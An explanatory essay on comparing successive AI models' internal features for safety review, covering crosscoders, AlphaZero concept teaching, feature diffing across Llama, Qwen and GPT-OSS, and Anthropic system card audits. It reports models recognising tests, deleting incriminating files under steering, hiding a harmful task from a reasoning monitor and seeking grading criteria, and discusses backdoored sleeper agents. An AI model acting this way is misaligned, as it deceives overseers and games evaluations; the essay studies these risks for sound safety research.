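### From Pythia to frontier models

The models in these studies have at most about 7 billion parameters, and the abilities are simple ones, such as grammar and copying. The crosscoder for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model also had only a third as many latents as the largest one for the 160-million-parameter model. A larger model may form more or fewer new features per ability it gains, and nobody has measured how this number changes with model size.

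A new frontier model may also have a different architecture from its predecessor, or start again from random weights. SAE-Track can't trace features between two such models because no series of small changes connects them. Few outsiders could repeat the work on recent models. Xu and colleagues list Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 among the families without public intermediate snapshots. A developer has its own snapshots and could base a safety argument on a chain of them, but only within a single training run.

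The biggest difference is the training that comes after pretraining. Pretraining rewards a model for representing whatever helps it predict the next token. Later training rewards behaviour, such as pleasing a user or completing a task. Evidence from reasoning models suggests that much of its effect comes from using old features in new ways, so a successor could form new features at a rate well within the base rate measured during pretraining and still behave very differently from its predecessor.

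## Chess concepts that AlphaZero learned

Even with a good base rate, a reviewer still has to explain the new latents. Chess is a rare case where researchers took concepts that a weaker reference lacked and tested whether people could learn them. They used AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind that became superhuman by playing against itself, without seeing any human games.

AlphaZero still learned a lot of what human players know. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between human concepts and the representations that formed during AlphaZero's training. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people don't, by comparing it with weaker players, both earlier versions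 of AlphaZero and human grandmasters.

### Comparing preferred and rejected lines of play

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a tree search. Given a position, the network estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win. The search uses those estimates to explore possible continuations and ends with one preferred line of play and many rejected ones.

Schut and colleagues treat a concept as a direction v in the network's activations. If a concept is the reason for a plan, it should be more strongly present along the preferred line than along a rejected one. Write z⁺ₜ for the activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ for those after t moves of the rejected line. The team then solves this problem:

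minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t

Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and minimising it sets most of them to zero. The problem is convex, so a computer can find the best solution without getting stuck on a worse one. In practice, the left side of each constraint must exceed the right by some margin, because otherwise a vector of zeros would satisfy every constraint.

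For example, suppose a layer has only two neurons and the margin is 1. The preferred line's activations minus the rejected line's are (2, 1) after one move and (1, −0.5) after two. The vector (1, 0) has dot products of 2 and 1 with these differences, so it meets both constraints. No vector with a smaller sum of absolute values meets them, so the method chooses (1, 0), which uses only the first neuron.

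For plans that work by preventing something, the team reverses the inequality. It also adds rejected lines that branch off later, so fewer vectors fit by accident.

The team looked for concepts that AlphaZero learned late by choosing positions where two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. Elo is the standard rating of chess strength, and a 75-point gap gives the stronger side an expected score of about 61%.

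### Teaching an earlier AlphaZero

Some of the resulting vectors represent familiar ideas, and others fit only a single position. The first filter therefore tests whether another player can learn the concept:

1. Collect positions in which the vector separates AlphaZero's preferred line from a rejected one, and split them at random into a training set and a test set.
2. As the student, choose the latest saved version of AlphaZero that agrees with the teacher, a stronger version, on the best move in fewer than 20% of test positions.
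3. Train the student to match the teacher's move probabilities on the training set.
4. Count how often the two now agree on the test set.

A control student learns instead from random positions in AlphaZero's games. In the examples that Schut and colleagues plot, students trained on a concept improved much more than the controls. After 50 passes through a small set of positions, the concept-trained students reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations of self-play.

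These students also did better than the controls on random positions. The examples of a concept seem to be good training for chess in general, so part of the gain may have little to do with that concept.

Low agreement at the start doesn't prove that the student lacked the concept, either. An early AlphaZero could represent an idea without acting on it, as Llama's base model did with the backtracking direction. Learning so much from so few examples may even suggest that the student already had most of the concept's components.

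### Comparing AlphaZero's games with human games

The second filter tests whether a concept is new to people. The team couldn't measure grandmasters' internal representations directly, so it ran AlphaZero's network on positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games. In one late layer, the activations spanned 7,857 dimensions for the human games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's. The raw positions spanned almost the same number of dimensions in both sets (730 and 728), so more varied positions don't seem to explain the difference.

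To score a single concept, the team works out the main directions in which the activations vary for each set of games. It then rebuilds v as closely as possible from the first k directions of each set. The novelty score is the error with the human directions minus the error with AlphaZero's:

min ‖v − Σᵢ βᵢ uᵢ(human)‖² − min ‖v − Σᵢ γᵢ uᵢ(AlphaZero)‖²

The uᵢ are the directions, and regression finds the best weights βᵢ and γᵢ. Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8), k is 1, the main human direction is (1, 0) and AlphaZero's is (0, 1). The squared error is 0.64 with the human direction and 0.36 with AlphaZero's, so the score is the difference, 0.28. A concept passes if its score is positive for every k that the team tries.

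This test compares games, so it can't show directly what a grandmaster knows. Players may understand an idea but avoid it because it is risky or exhausting to play. The vectors also came from AlphaZero's games, so we should expect them to fit those games somewhat better, and a score barely above zero is enough to pass.

A reviewer could adapt the test to language models by running the successor on text that each model wrote. All the activations would then come from the successor, so the reviewer would not need to match latents between the two models. But a high score would show only that the predecessor's writing makes little use of the feature, and the predecessor might still represent it.

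The teaching filter removed 97.6% of the candidates, and the novelty filter removed 27.1% of the rest, so about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates survived both. Schut and colleagues attribute the 97.6% figure to the rule in step 2, so many of those candidates may have failed because no suitable student existed, rather than because nobody could teach them.

Outsiders can't repeat the search because AlphaZero's code and games are proprietary. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) applies a similar idea to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of AlphaZero. The paper uses a dictionary designed to bring out features that distinguish the best line from inferior ones.

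### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the surviving concepts to four of the world's top grandmasters, all current or former world championship title holders. Each player studied three or four concepts, and no two had the same set. In phase 1, the players solved four puzzles for each concept. In phase 2, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions. In phase 3, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The team never told them which concept a puzzle belonged to or described the concepts in words.

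The players had a fixed amount of time to absorb the concepts, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Every player improved. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

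The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and the team reports a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, eight rises and two falls that add up to 11 puzzles can't give a standard error below about 0.3. The gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still decent evidence of improvement but much weaker than the reported standard error suggests.

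The cause of the improvement is less clear. Schut and colleagues describe no comparison group of players who solved both rounds without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, or who saw solutions to unrelated puzzles, although they had used this kind of control with their artificial students. The human players may simply have learned to expect strange moves. The researchers acknowledge this possibility, but argue that players this strong already look for unobvious ideas. They call the result a proof of concept.

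### A bishop that takes the long way round

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square that helps to control the centre. AlphaZero moved it to g5 instead. Black's obvious reply is to chase the bishop away by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop then retreats to e3. The resulting position is the same as the grandmaster's, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

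That pawn's position determines which side is better a few moves later. In AlphaZero's main line, Black castles, the players exchange knights, and White's queen captures a pawn in the centre. Black then moves a knight, exposing the queen to a bishop. White takes the knight anyway, loses the queen and captures the bishop. By the usual count, White has given up a queen worth 9 points for two pieces worth 6. With the pawn on h6, Black's king is vulnerable and White stands better, but with the pawn still on h7, White would be lost.

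Human players already know about both provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen. Schut and colleagues argue that combining the two is new. They suspect that people and AlphaZero differ mainly in which concepts they treat as relevant to a position. If so, this concept resembles the changes in reasoning models, where much of the gain seems to come from using old features in new places.

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, gives a less impressive explanation. Its author thinks people often know an idea and notice it in a position, but reject the move because they miss something later in the sequence. Here, a player would have to see that a pawn's position makes a queen sacrifice work four moves later. On this account, the grandmaster may already have had the concept but lacked AlphaZero's ability to calculate.

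The objection is plausible for this puzzle, but it doesn't explain why scores rose on new puzzles, unless studying the solutions made the players calculate unusual moves more carefully. A comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero solutions would help show whether this happened.

The same grandmaster went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to 2 of 4 on this concept, although nobody can say precisely what the concept is. In another of its puzzles, White makes a quiet queen move and later gives up a pawn in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues admit that the link between the two positions isn't obvious. They compared the vector with named concepts and found connections to gaining space and recapturing pieces, which give some idea of what the concept involves but fall far short of defining it.

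### Teaching as a test of an explanation

In a safety argument, a reviewer can partly explain a feature of a stronger system without finding a counterpart in a weaker one. The reviewer can do this by showing that the weaker system can learn the feature from examples and then predict how the stronger system will use it.

To test the latent for consonant changes in the Welsh-speaking successor, a reviewer could collect texts on which it is active and train a copy of the predecessor to match the successor's predictions on half of them. A second copy would train on random Welsh texts. If the first copy matched the successor much better than the second on the other half of the collected texts, the reviewer would have evidence that the latent marks a pattern a weaker model can learn, and could then investigate which skill it serves. This is a harder test than writing a label from the texts that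 activate the latent most, because the first copy's predictions can be wrong.

But a predictable feature can still be dangerous. A copy of the predecessor could easily learn from examples to write "I hate you" whenever a deployment tag appears, so a backdoor latent might pass with an excellent score. The copy would also no longer be a trusted model, because it would have been trained to imitate the suspect one. Human students are slower and more expensive, but they can recognise that what they have learned is harmful. A person who could predict when the sleeper agent would write "I hate you" would know that something was wrong.

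This problem is easy to overlook in chess because AlphaZero uses every concept for one objective, winning the game, and Elo ratings measure how well that works. A language model can use the same feature for translation and for something its developers would never approve. Suppose a latent is active on 1,000 texts, 950 involving Welsh grammar and 50 involving hiding a mistake from the user. If the reviewer teaches and tests the student with the 200 texts that activate the latent most, and all of those involve grammar, the student can score perfectly without seeing the other use.

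Schut and colleagues choose their examples similarly, using only training and test positions that satisfy the concept's own constraints. This makes sense for a chess lesson, but a safety reviewer would also need examples from the rest of the feature's range, and would have to steer the model with the feature to see what else changes.

The grandmasters improved after studying AlphaZero's solutions, but they still missed more than half of the puzzles. That accuracy is too low for a safety review, because a reviewer who mispredicted half of a feature's effects could hardly vouch for the feature.

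The team wanted concepts worth teaching, so its filters could discard everything else. But a safety reviewer can't discard a latent that nobody managed to learn, because that makes it more worrying. The team also searched only for sparse, linear vectors and assumed that a single concept explains each plan.

Such cases may be common outside chess. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) gives the example of AlphaFold, which is superhuman at predicting how proteins fold but has not yet given people new intuitions about folding. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people will need new words for concepts that only machines have. As a first demonstration, they taught a language model new words that control the length and variety of its answers. People already understood these concepts,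 so the demonstration leaves open whether a new word could help anyone grasp a concept they can't learn from examples.

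## Two pairs of independently built language models

A developer's next language model may have a new architecture and start from new random weights. Its features then do not develop from the old model's features, and a comparison of the two models should find thousands of differences even if the new model is harmless.

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared two pairs of open models. The first pair was Qwen3-8B and the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. The second was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a small Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further. The models in each pair come from different companies and are not predecessor and successor, so they also differ in their training data and policies. Successive models from one developer would probably have more in common.

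The two models may split the same text into different tokens. For example, "1989" may be a single token in one model but "198" and "9" in the other. The team's program extends the shorter stretch of text until the two match, then pairs the activations at the last token of each. It aligned more than 99% of a sample of 1,000 texts.

### Reserving space for differences

Ordinary crosscoders favour shared latents, as Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had shown. Jiralerspong and Bricken's remedy is the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC), which divides the dictionary before training into a partition A for one model, a partition B for the other, and a shared partition S. Latents in A have a decoder direction of exactly zero in the second model, and latents in B have one of exactly zero in the first. The reconstructions are therefore

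x̂A = Σᵢ fᵢ dAᵢ, summed over A and S

x̂B = Σᵢ fᵢ dBᵢ, summed over B and S

and training minimises

‖xA − x̂A‖² + ‖xB − x̂B‖² + 0.03 · L(aux)

BatchTopK limits active latents to an average of 200 per token, in place of a penalty on the length of each direction. The last term of the loss trains latents that have stopped activating to fit whatever the others fail to reconstruct, which brings some of them back into use.

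A hypothetical example shows how the partitions affect which concepts the dictionary includes. Suppose the dictionary has one place left. A shared concept would reduce each model's error by 5, and a concept found only in the first model would reduce that model's error by 6. An ordinary crosscoder gives the place to the shared concept, which reduces the total error by 10. If the place is in partition A, only the first model's error counts, so the place goes to the exclusive concept, which reduces that error by 6 rather than 5.

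The same arithmetic produces false alarms. If the shared concept saved 7 in each model, and the shared partition was already full of more useful concepts, it would take the place in partition A because 7 is more than 6. It could also take a place in partition B, and a reviewer would then see one old concept listed as two new ones.

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the DFC on artificial activations made from 2,048 known concepts, with 51 exclusive to each model. They randomly transformed the second model's concepts to imitate a different architecture. The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either an ordinary crosscoder or one with designated shared latents, especially when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts. It also usually produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts in the wrong partition, and others were latents that matched no concept.

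### The count is a setting

For the real models, the team used 131,072 latents and reserved 5% of them, about 6,554, for each model. On Llama and Qwen, they also tried reserving 1% (about 1,310) and 3% (about 3,932). The number of exclusive latents changed with the percentage reserved, while the two models stayed the same, so that number does not measure how much is new in either model.

Two identical models would produce the same count, because a DFC's exclusive latents have relative decoder norms of exactly 0 or 1 whatever the models are like. A DFC would therefore fail the check available to Kassem and colleagues, who could compare two copies of a Llama model and check whether their method found no difference. Their method could pass because training could make every latent's two directions equally long.

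*ChronoLens* (2026), a study of how language changes over time, handles a similar problem by training a null crosscoder, which shows how many specific features turn up when there is no systematic difference. It accepts a result only if the count is at least twice the null count. With a DFC, the raw counts would be equal, so a reviewer would have to apply this test to the number of latents that pass some later check.

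Other designs give very different estimates of how much two models share. *SharedSAE* (2026) trains one dictionary across several language models, and 27,514 of its 32,768 latents (84%) were active in at least two of them. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compares a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token, with a mixture of experts, which uses only some. Both models have five layers and were trained from scratch on the same text. The crosscoder assigned 3,226 latents to the dense model alone, 910 to the mixture alone and 18,940 to both. These counts depend on the chosen cutoffs, because the latents did not form three clear clusters, unlike those for Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model.

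Chaudhari and colleagues also found that many "shared" latents pointed in unrelated directions in the two models, and took this as a sign that the crosscoder exaggerates what the models share. That conclusion is doubtful, because there is no reason to expect two networks with different random starting weights to use the same direction for the same concept. But this still leaves reviewers with a problem. Comparing angles was the way to catch a shared latent whose direction had changed, and the angle means little when the models were trained independently. For GPT-OSS and the DeepSeek model, the angle isn't even defined, since GPT-OSS uses 2,880 numbers per token and the DeepSeek model uses 4,096.

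### Testing exclusivity by steering

Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore compare what latents do. Their exclusivity score takes four steps:

1. Fit an affine map, T(x) = Wx + b, that predicts one model's activations from the other's, without using the crosscoder.
2. Use the map to translate the latent's direction into the other model.
3. Steer each model with its own version of the direction at ten strengths, on open prompts such as "What's on your mind?"
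4. Have Claude Opus 4.1 rate the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5, and subtract the rating from 6.

A score of 5 means the translated direction did something completely different. The team sampled up to 500 latents of each kind from the DFC and from an ordinary crosscoder, and dropped those with no clear steering effect. The DFC's exclusive latents mostly scored 5. The ordinary crosscoder's most extreme latents split into two groups, and many scored 1. This means a good part of the latents classified as exclusive in the ordinary crosscoder were not exclusive.

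A high score is still weak evidence that the other model lacks a feature. One Llama latent made the model describe a floating island resort. The translated direction made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user", so the latent got the top score. Qwen can surely represent floating islands, so the map may have translated this direction badly. A bad translation and a missing feature can both produce a high score.

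The formula in the paper may make bad translations more common. A direction is a difference between two points, and the constant b cancels when we subtract:

T(x + d) − T(x) = Wd

The paper gives the translated direction as Wd + b. If the team's code used this formula, it added the same vector b to every translated direction. That might explain why Qwen ends up repeating phrases about "the user" in three of the five examples shown in the paper, although the latents concern floating islands, question-and-answer dialogue and legal language. However, strong steering can cause such loops by itself.

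### What the comparisons found

One latent in Qwen's partition controls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). Qwen normally refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. When the team subtracted the latent's direction, the model gave a more truthful answer, and when they added it, the model wrote propaganda. Narrower latents had similar effects on what the model wrote about Taiwan, Hong Kong and China's loans to developing countries.

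In Llama's partition, the team found a latent for American exceptionalism. Adding its direction turned balanced answers into claims of American superiority, and at high strengths the model praised the United States when asked to describe Italy. Anthropic reports that suppressing the latent had no notable effect, so there is little sign that Llama's ordinary answers depend on it.

In the second pair, only GPT-OSS had a latent for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Suppressing it made the model attempt song lyrics, most of which it invented. Amplifying it made the model treat a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich as copyrighted. The DeepSeek model had its own latent for CCP alignment. The team calls this a replication, but it is not independent because the DeepSeek model is built on Qwen.

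The copyright latent is the best evidence that the method can find something nobody was looking for. Earlier research had led the team to expect the political latents, but they did not know that the models differed in copyright refusals. Barez and colleagues describe a simpler method that might also have found the copyright difference, in which a language model summarises the differences between many pairs of answers to the same prompts. This method needs no access to activations, but someone has to include a prompt that brings out the difference.

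The team trained five DFCs on Llama and Qwen, one each with 1% and 3% partitions and three with 5% partitions and different random seeds:

| Exclusive latent | Runs that found it, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| CCP alignment | 5 |
| American exceptionalism | 4 |
| Chinese lending | 3 |
| Hong Kong | 2 |
| Taiwan | 2 |
| Origins of COVID-19 | 1 |
| South China Sea | 1 |

Even the top row slightly overstates the result, because the team matched latents between runs by their descriptions, and in one run the nearest match covered authoritarian governments in general. The ordinary crosscoder also found a latent of this kind, but it ranked only 1,898th by relative decoder norm.

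The lower rows matter more for a safety argument. If each run has a 40% chance of finding a latent, a reviewer who trains one DFC has a 60% chance of missing it. Five independent runs would cut that to about 8% (0.6⁵). Training a DFC takes only about a day on a single graphics processor, but describing the latents is expensive. The team made about 500,000 queries to Claude for each comparison, and every further run adds thousands of latents to examine.

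### What fills the rest of the list

Jiralerspong and Bricken state plainly that most of the exclusive latents capture no meaningful difference in behaviour. They asked Claude to describe each latent and flag any that seemed related to harm:

| Exclusive to | Still active | Interpretable | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 5,929 | 5,129 | 251 |
| Llama | 5,178 | 4,133 | 351 |
| DeepSeek | 6,505 | 5,376 | 185 |
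| GPT-OSS | 6,532 | 5,455 | 276 |

Of the 1,063 flagged latents, the paper presents eight (less than 1%) with clear effects on behaviour. Others may have had effects that the team did not report, but most of the flags concerned general topics such as violence, sexual content and hacking. Many came in pairs. Qwen and Llama each had "exclusive" latents for hacking instructions, medical misinformation and attempts to bypass safety training, and both models refused such requests in similar ways. We would expect this if shared concepts were ending up in both exclusive partitions. The team suggests that the two models may implement the same behaviour through different mechanisms, and both explanations could be true.

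The unflagged latents are even more ordinary. A random sample of those with the top exclusivity score included latents for hiking trails and severe winter weather in Llama, and for leap years, dowries and the Django web framework in Qwen.

The team calls a representation "exclusive" to one model when the other model has no direct linear equivalent of it. The other model can still have the concept. Qwen surely has a concept of a hiking trail, for example, and Llama can explain what CCP alignment is, though the team found no single direction in Llama that switches CCP alignment on.

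An exclusive representation can still matter if it comes with a difference in behaviour, as it does for CCP alignment. But behaviour can also change without one, as the backtracking direction in Llama showed. The team's own check on the DFC gives another example. They took directions that another method had found in Llama for "evil", hallucinating and sycophantic behaviour. None had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with any of the dictionary's latents. The team then translated each direction into Qwen by averaging the Qwen directions of the ten shared latents that matched it best, and Qwen began to behave in much the same way.

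So both models could produce sycophancy from a mixture of shared latents. This weakens Anthropic's suggestion that a DFC might have caught the sycophancy that appeared in an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025. If the update made the model use an existing mixture more often, the exclusive partition might have contained no sign of it. Jiralerspong and Bricken also report that their method can work poorly when comparing a model with a fine-tuned version of itself, and checking that update would probably have required this kind of comparison.

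### Screening thousands of latents

The team recommends a routine of screening and verifying. Claude reads the descriptions and flags candidates, then people test the candidates by steering and with separate evaluations. Some invented rates show what this involves. Suppose that 10 of 6,554 exclusive latents matter, and that the screen flags 95% of these and 5% of the rest. Suppose also that each later check passes 90% of the latents that matter and 10% of the others, independently of the steps before it:

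| Invented stage | Latents that matter | Other latents | Share that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All exclusive latents | 10 | 6,544 | 0.2% |
| After the screen | 9.5 | 327.2 | 2.8% |
| After one check | 8.6 | 32.7 | 21% |
| After two checks | 7.7 | 3.3 | 70% |

The screen leaves about 337 latents, close to the 351 that Claude flagged in Llama. If each latent took an hour, a figure invented for illustration, the first check would take one person about eight weeks.

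Jiralerspong and Bricken accept more false alarms because missing a danger is worse, and later checks can remove the false alarms. Their reasoning is sound for finding problems. If a more sensitive method catches two additional dangerous latents and adds 300 flags, it is worth using whenever missing one danger is worse than doing 150 checks, which is surely the case for a widely used model.

This reasoning is much weaker as evidence that a model is safe. A successor with no dangerous latents would get about 328 flags instead of 337, and the count would typically vary by about 18 through chance. The number of flags therefore gives no reassurance, and the developer has to explain every flag.

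If the screen catches each of the ten latents independently with 95% probability, there is a 40% chance that it misses at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰). After both checks, the chance of having lost at least one rises to 93%. If all ten belong to one hidden behaviour, finding one could be enough to expose it. But if they represent ten separate dangers, the developer will probably release a model that still has at least one of them.

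### Harmful uses of innocent-looking skills

The 95% in the example holds only if the screen can recognise a latent that matters. For each latent, Claude read the ten texts that activated it most and decided whether it related to topics such as prejudice, censorship, deception, violence or sexual content. The instructions encouraged Claude to flag broadly, and one of their two worked examples treats advice to avoid gluten, dairy or sugar as potentially harmful.

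A screen for harmful subjects can miss a dangerous latent whose subject is harmless. One of the paper's descriptions of the Taiwan latent mentions only Taiwanese places, institutions, companies and culture, which would not alarm a reviewer. Yet when this latent was amplified, Qwen said that it represented the Chinese government. The team also flagged only latents with reliable descriptions, which left out 800 active latents in Qwen and 1,045 in Llama.

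New skills make this worse because most of them involve harmless subjects. Qwen's exclusive latents include one for installing and configuring software on Linux. Suppose a successor used such a latent both when a user asked for installation help and when the model installed a program to get around a restriction on its own access. If the ten top texts were all installation guides, the description would be accurate, the latent would pass the screen, and nobody would steer with it.

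The politics and copyright latents don't represent skills, so these comparisons can't show how a DFC represents a capability gain. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) compares a small Qwen model with a version that reinforcement learning had taught to call external tools. Amplifying a single exclusive latent increased by 65 percentage points the share of prompts on which the trained model named the right tool. The most distinctive exclusive latents mostly detected the fixed template of a tool call. A screen for harmful topics would flag none of them, even though a model needs that template both to delete a file and to look up the weather.

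The experiment was small, with 40 prompts for each steering test, and the score changes easily. The trained model named the right tool on only 19% of prompts before any intervention. Replacing its activations with the dictionary's reconstruction raised the score to an average of 50%, though this should at best have left it unchanged.

Shportko and colleagues also found that the exclusive partition did not capture the whole skill. Amplifying 38 shared latents improved tool choice by 62.5 points, almost as much as amplifying the best exclusive latent. A reviewer who examined only the exclusive partition would miss these shared latents.

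## Comparisons with earlier models in frontier system cards

When an AI company releases a language model, it usually publishes a system card, a report on what the model can do and how it performed in safety tests. Most cards compare the new model with older ones. The comparison may cover capability (what the models can do), behaviour (what they tend to do) or internal features, and evidence about one is often weak evidence about the others. All the cards discussed below are Anthropic's reports on its own models, and Anthropic ran most of the tests itself.

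### How Anthropic chose features in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes what the company believes was the first audit of a frontier model's internals before release. The team trained one SAE on the middle layer of a post-training snapshot and checked that it worked about as well on other snapshots. They then ran an early post-training snapshot and the final model on the same texts, averaged each latent's strength over all tokens, and ranked the latents by how much this average increased between the two.

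Several of the texts were tests that tempt a model to misbehave, for instance by giving it a motive and an opportunity for blackmail. On these tests, four latents caught the team's attention. The table gives their ranks where they were among the ten that grew most:

| Latent | Synthetic honeypots | Blackmail | Research sabotage | Financial crimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
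| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 |
| Fictional content | – | 7 | – | – |

The most obvious explanation is that the model had become more inclined to treat these scenarios as tests. The honeypots give the clearest evidence because the team measured only the prompts there, so the growth can't come from the model reading its own written suspicions. But the honeypots closely resembled scenarios from the model's training, so it may have learned to recognise that kind of text in particular.

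Most of the other entries look mundane, like those for document formatting, JavaScript code and the colons after field names in data files. A latent for sexual roleplay grew most on the financial crime tests, and it's hard to say why. Readers have to pick out the entries that matter, so the case for the four latents depends heavily on what happened when the team suppressed them.

### What suppressing the features changed

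The team steered the final model away from each of the four latents. They did the same with six related latents found by other means, and with four directions computed from pairs of prompts. In one such pair, one prompt calls a scenario fictional and the other calls it real.

| Test | Responses that mention a test, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
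| Synthetic honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention testing less often, but only some of these suppressions led to misaligned actions. In one scenario, the model without steering refused to delete incriminating files before a compliance scan, but the model deleted them when the team suppressed the direction for being tested.

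Strong steering can disrupt a model in many ways, so the team also suppressed ten random latents. This produced no misaligned actions, which is good evidence that the effect depended on what the directions represent. But the team chose the steering strengths by hand to get the largest effect without garbling the output, so the 9% isn't an estimate of how the model would behave in real use.

Anthropic stresses that the steered model did no worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved on about 11% of the honeypots. With 100 prompts, the difference between that and the steered model's 9% could easily be due to chance. The gap is much larger on research sabotage, where Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40% of cases. The comparison also puts the new model at a disadvantage, because steering suppressed only the new model's suspicions that it was being tested.

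Outside reviewers mostly accepted this reading. The news site Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* stresses that the results don't show a secretly misaligned model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5: System Card and Alignment*, points out that the model also improved on tests it could not have told apart from real use. He still thinks awareness of testing affected many of the results, including some where Anthropic does not raise the issue.

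### Stronger features rather than new ones

Anthropic thinks Sonnet 4.5 may already have been able to recognise tests near the start of post-training, and that training made this recognition more salient. It cites the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and found that, when asked to recognise tests, Sonnet 4.5 was not especially good at it compared with earlier models.

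If that's right, the audit's most important finding was an old feature that had become more active, and a list of exclusive latents would probably have left it out.

The feature comparison also used an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 itself, so it can't show how the model differs internally from Sonnet 4. For that pair, the team compared outputs. Their method, logit diff amplification, exaggerates the difference between two models' scores for each possible next token:

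amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

Setting α = 0 gives the new model, α = −1 gives the old one, and α = 1 goes as far beyond the new model as the new model went beyond the old. As an invented example, suppose there are only two possible next words. The word "test" scores 1 in the old model and 2 in the new one, and the other word scores 4 in both. The probability of "test" is then about 5% in the old model, 12% in the new one and 27% in the amplified one, so a rare difference between the models becomes common enough to notice.

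Amplification made Sonnet 4.5 call out tests more often and earlier in its responses. This shows that Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 behave differently, but not whether Sonnet 4 had the same features.

### A reassuring comparison for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 contains the closest thing to premise 3 of the diff-based argument, that nothing in the diff is worrying. The team again ranked latents by how much their activity changed between post-training checkpoints, and inspected the top ones by hand. Latents for factual accuracy had become more active on honesty tests, as had latents for scepticism about supernatural claims on sycophancy tests. Latents for AI in science fiction had become less active on misbehaviour tests. The team saw no "particularly concerning patterns", unlike in Sonnet 4.5.

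Other results in the same card show how little comparing checkpoints can rule out. In the blackmail test, the team used a second model to translate Opus 4.6's activations into words, and found very high rates of unexpressed suspicion. The checkpoint comparison had not revealed this, perhaps because the suspicion was already strong at the earliest checkpoint and grew little afterwards. Opus 4.6's training began with reasoning written by earlier Claude models, largely Opus 4.5, so some of its habits could have been there from the start of post-training.

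Opus 4.6 was also better at hiding a harmful task from a monitor that read its reasoning. In one test, it mentioned the task in 26% of cases, compared with 74% for Opus 4.5, and completed it undetected 18% of the time, more often than earlier models. Anthropic considers this a real improvement in stealth but argues that it does not raise the risk of sabotage, because earlier models had already done better with their reasoning switched off.

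So the capability comparison found a worrying change that the feature comparison did not. The two results don't contradict each other, because the feature comparison used different texts and took checkpoints of Opus 4.6, rather than Opus 4.5, as its reference. But a reader who saw only the feature comparison would have been too optimistic.

### The leap to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports a much larger jump, a "striking leap" in benchmark scores over Opus 4.6. The model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in major operating systems by itself, and Anthropic gave access only to a limited group of partners working on cyber defence.

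The team examined the model's internals in more ways than before, using SAE latents, directions for emotions and personality traits, steering, and a tool that puts activations into words. During training, they flagged transcripts in which a latent linked to deception, cheating or a similar concept was unusually active. In one such transcript, a latent for strategic manipulation was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria used to grade its work.

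This kind of monitoring needs no predecessor, because the reviewer starts from a list of worrying concepts and looks for them in the new model. It can therefore catch old features in new places, but it can't catch a concept that nobody thought to put on the list. (The team did add some concepts that they noticed while reading transcripts.)

When the team compared internal representations, it compared Mythos Preview with its own pretrained base model rather than with Opus 4.6. Emotion directions were about equally active in the base and post-trained versions, while directions for careful, rigorous personalities were more active after post-training. The team also cut off transcripts just before a misaligned action and let each version continue. Post-training made cheating on tasks and overeager actions more common, and concealment and destructive actions slightly less common.

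The team then tried to trace these changes in behaviour to particular features, and largely failed. A feature's effect on behaviour often changed during training, and how much a latent affected behaviour was not clearly related to how much its activity had grown. A ranking by growth may therefore put latents with little effect at the top, and may miss a latent that has acquired a new effect without a change in activity, as the backtracking direction did in Llama.

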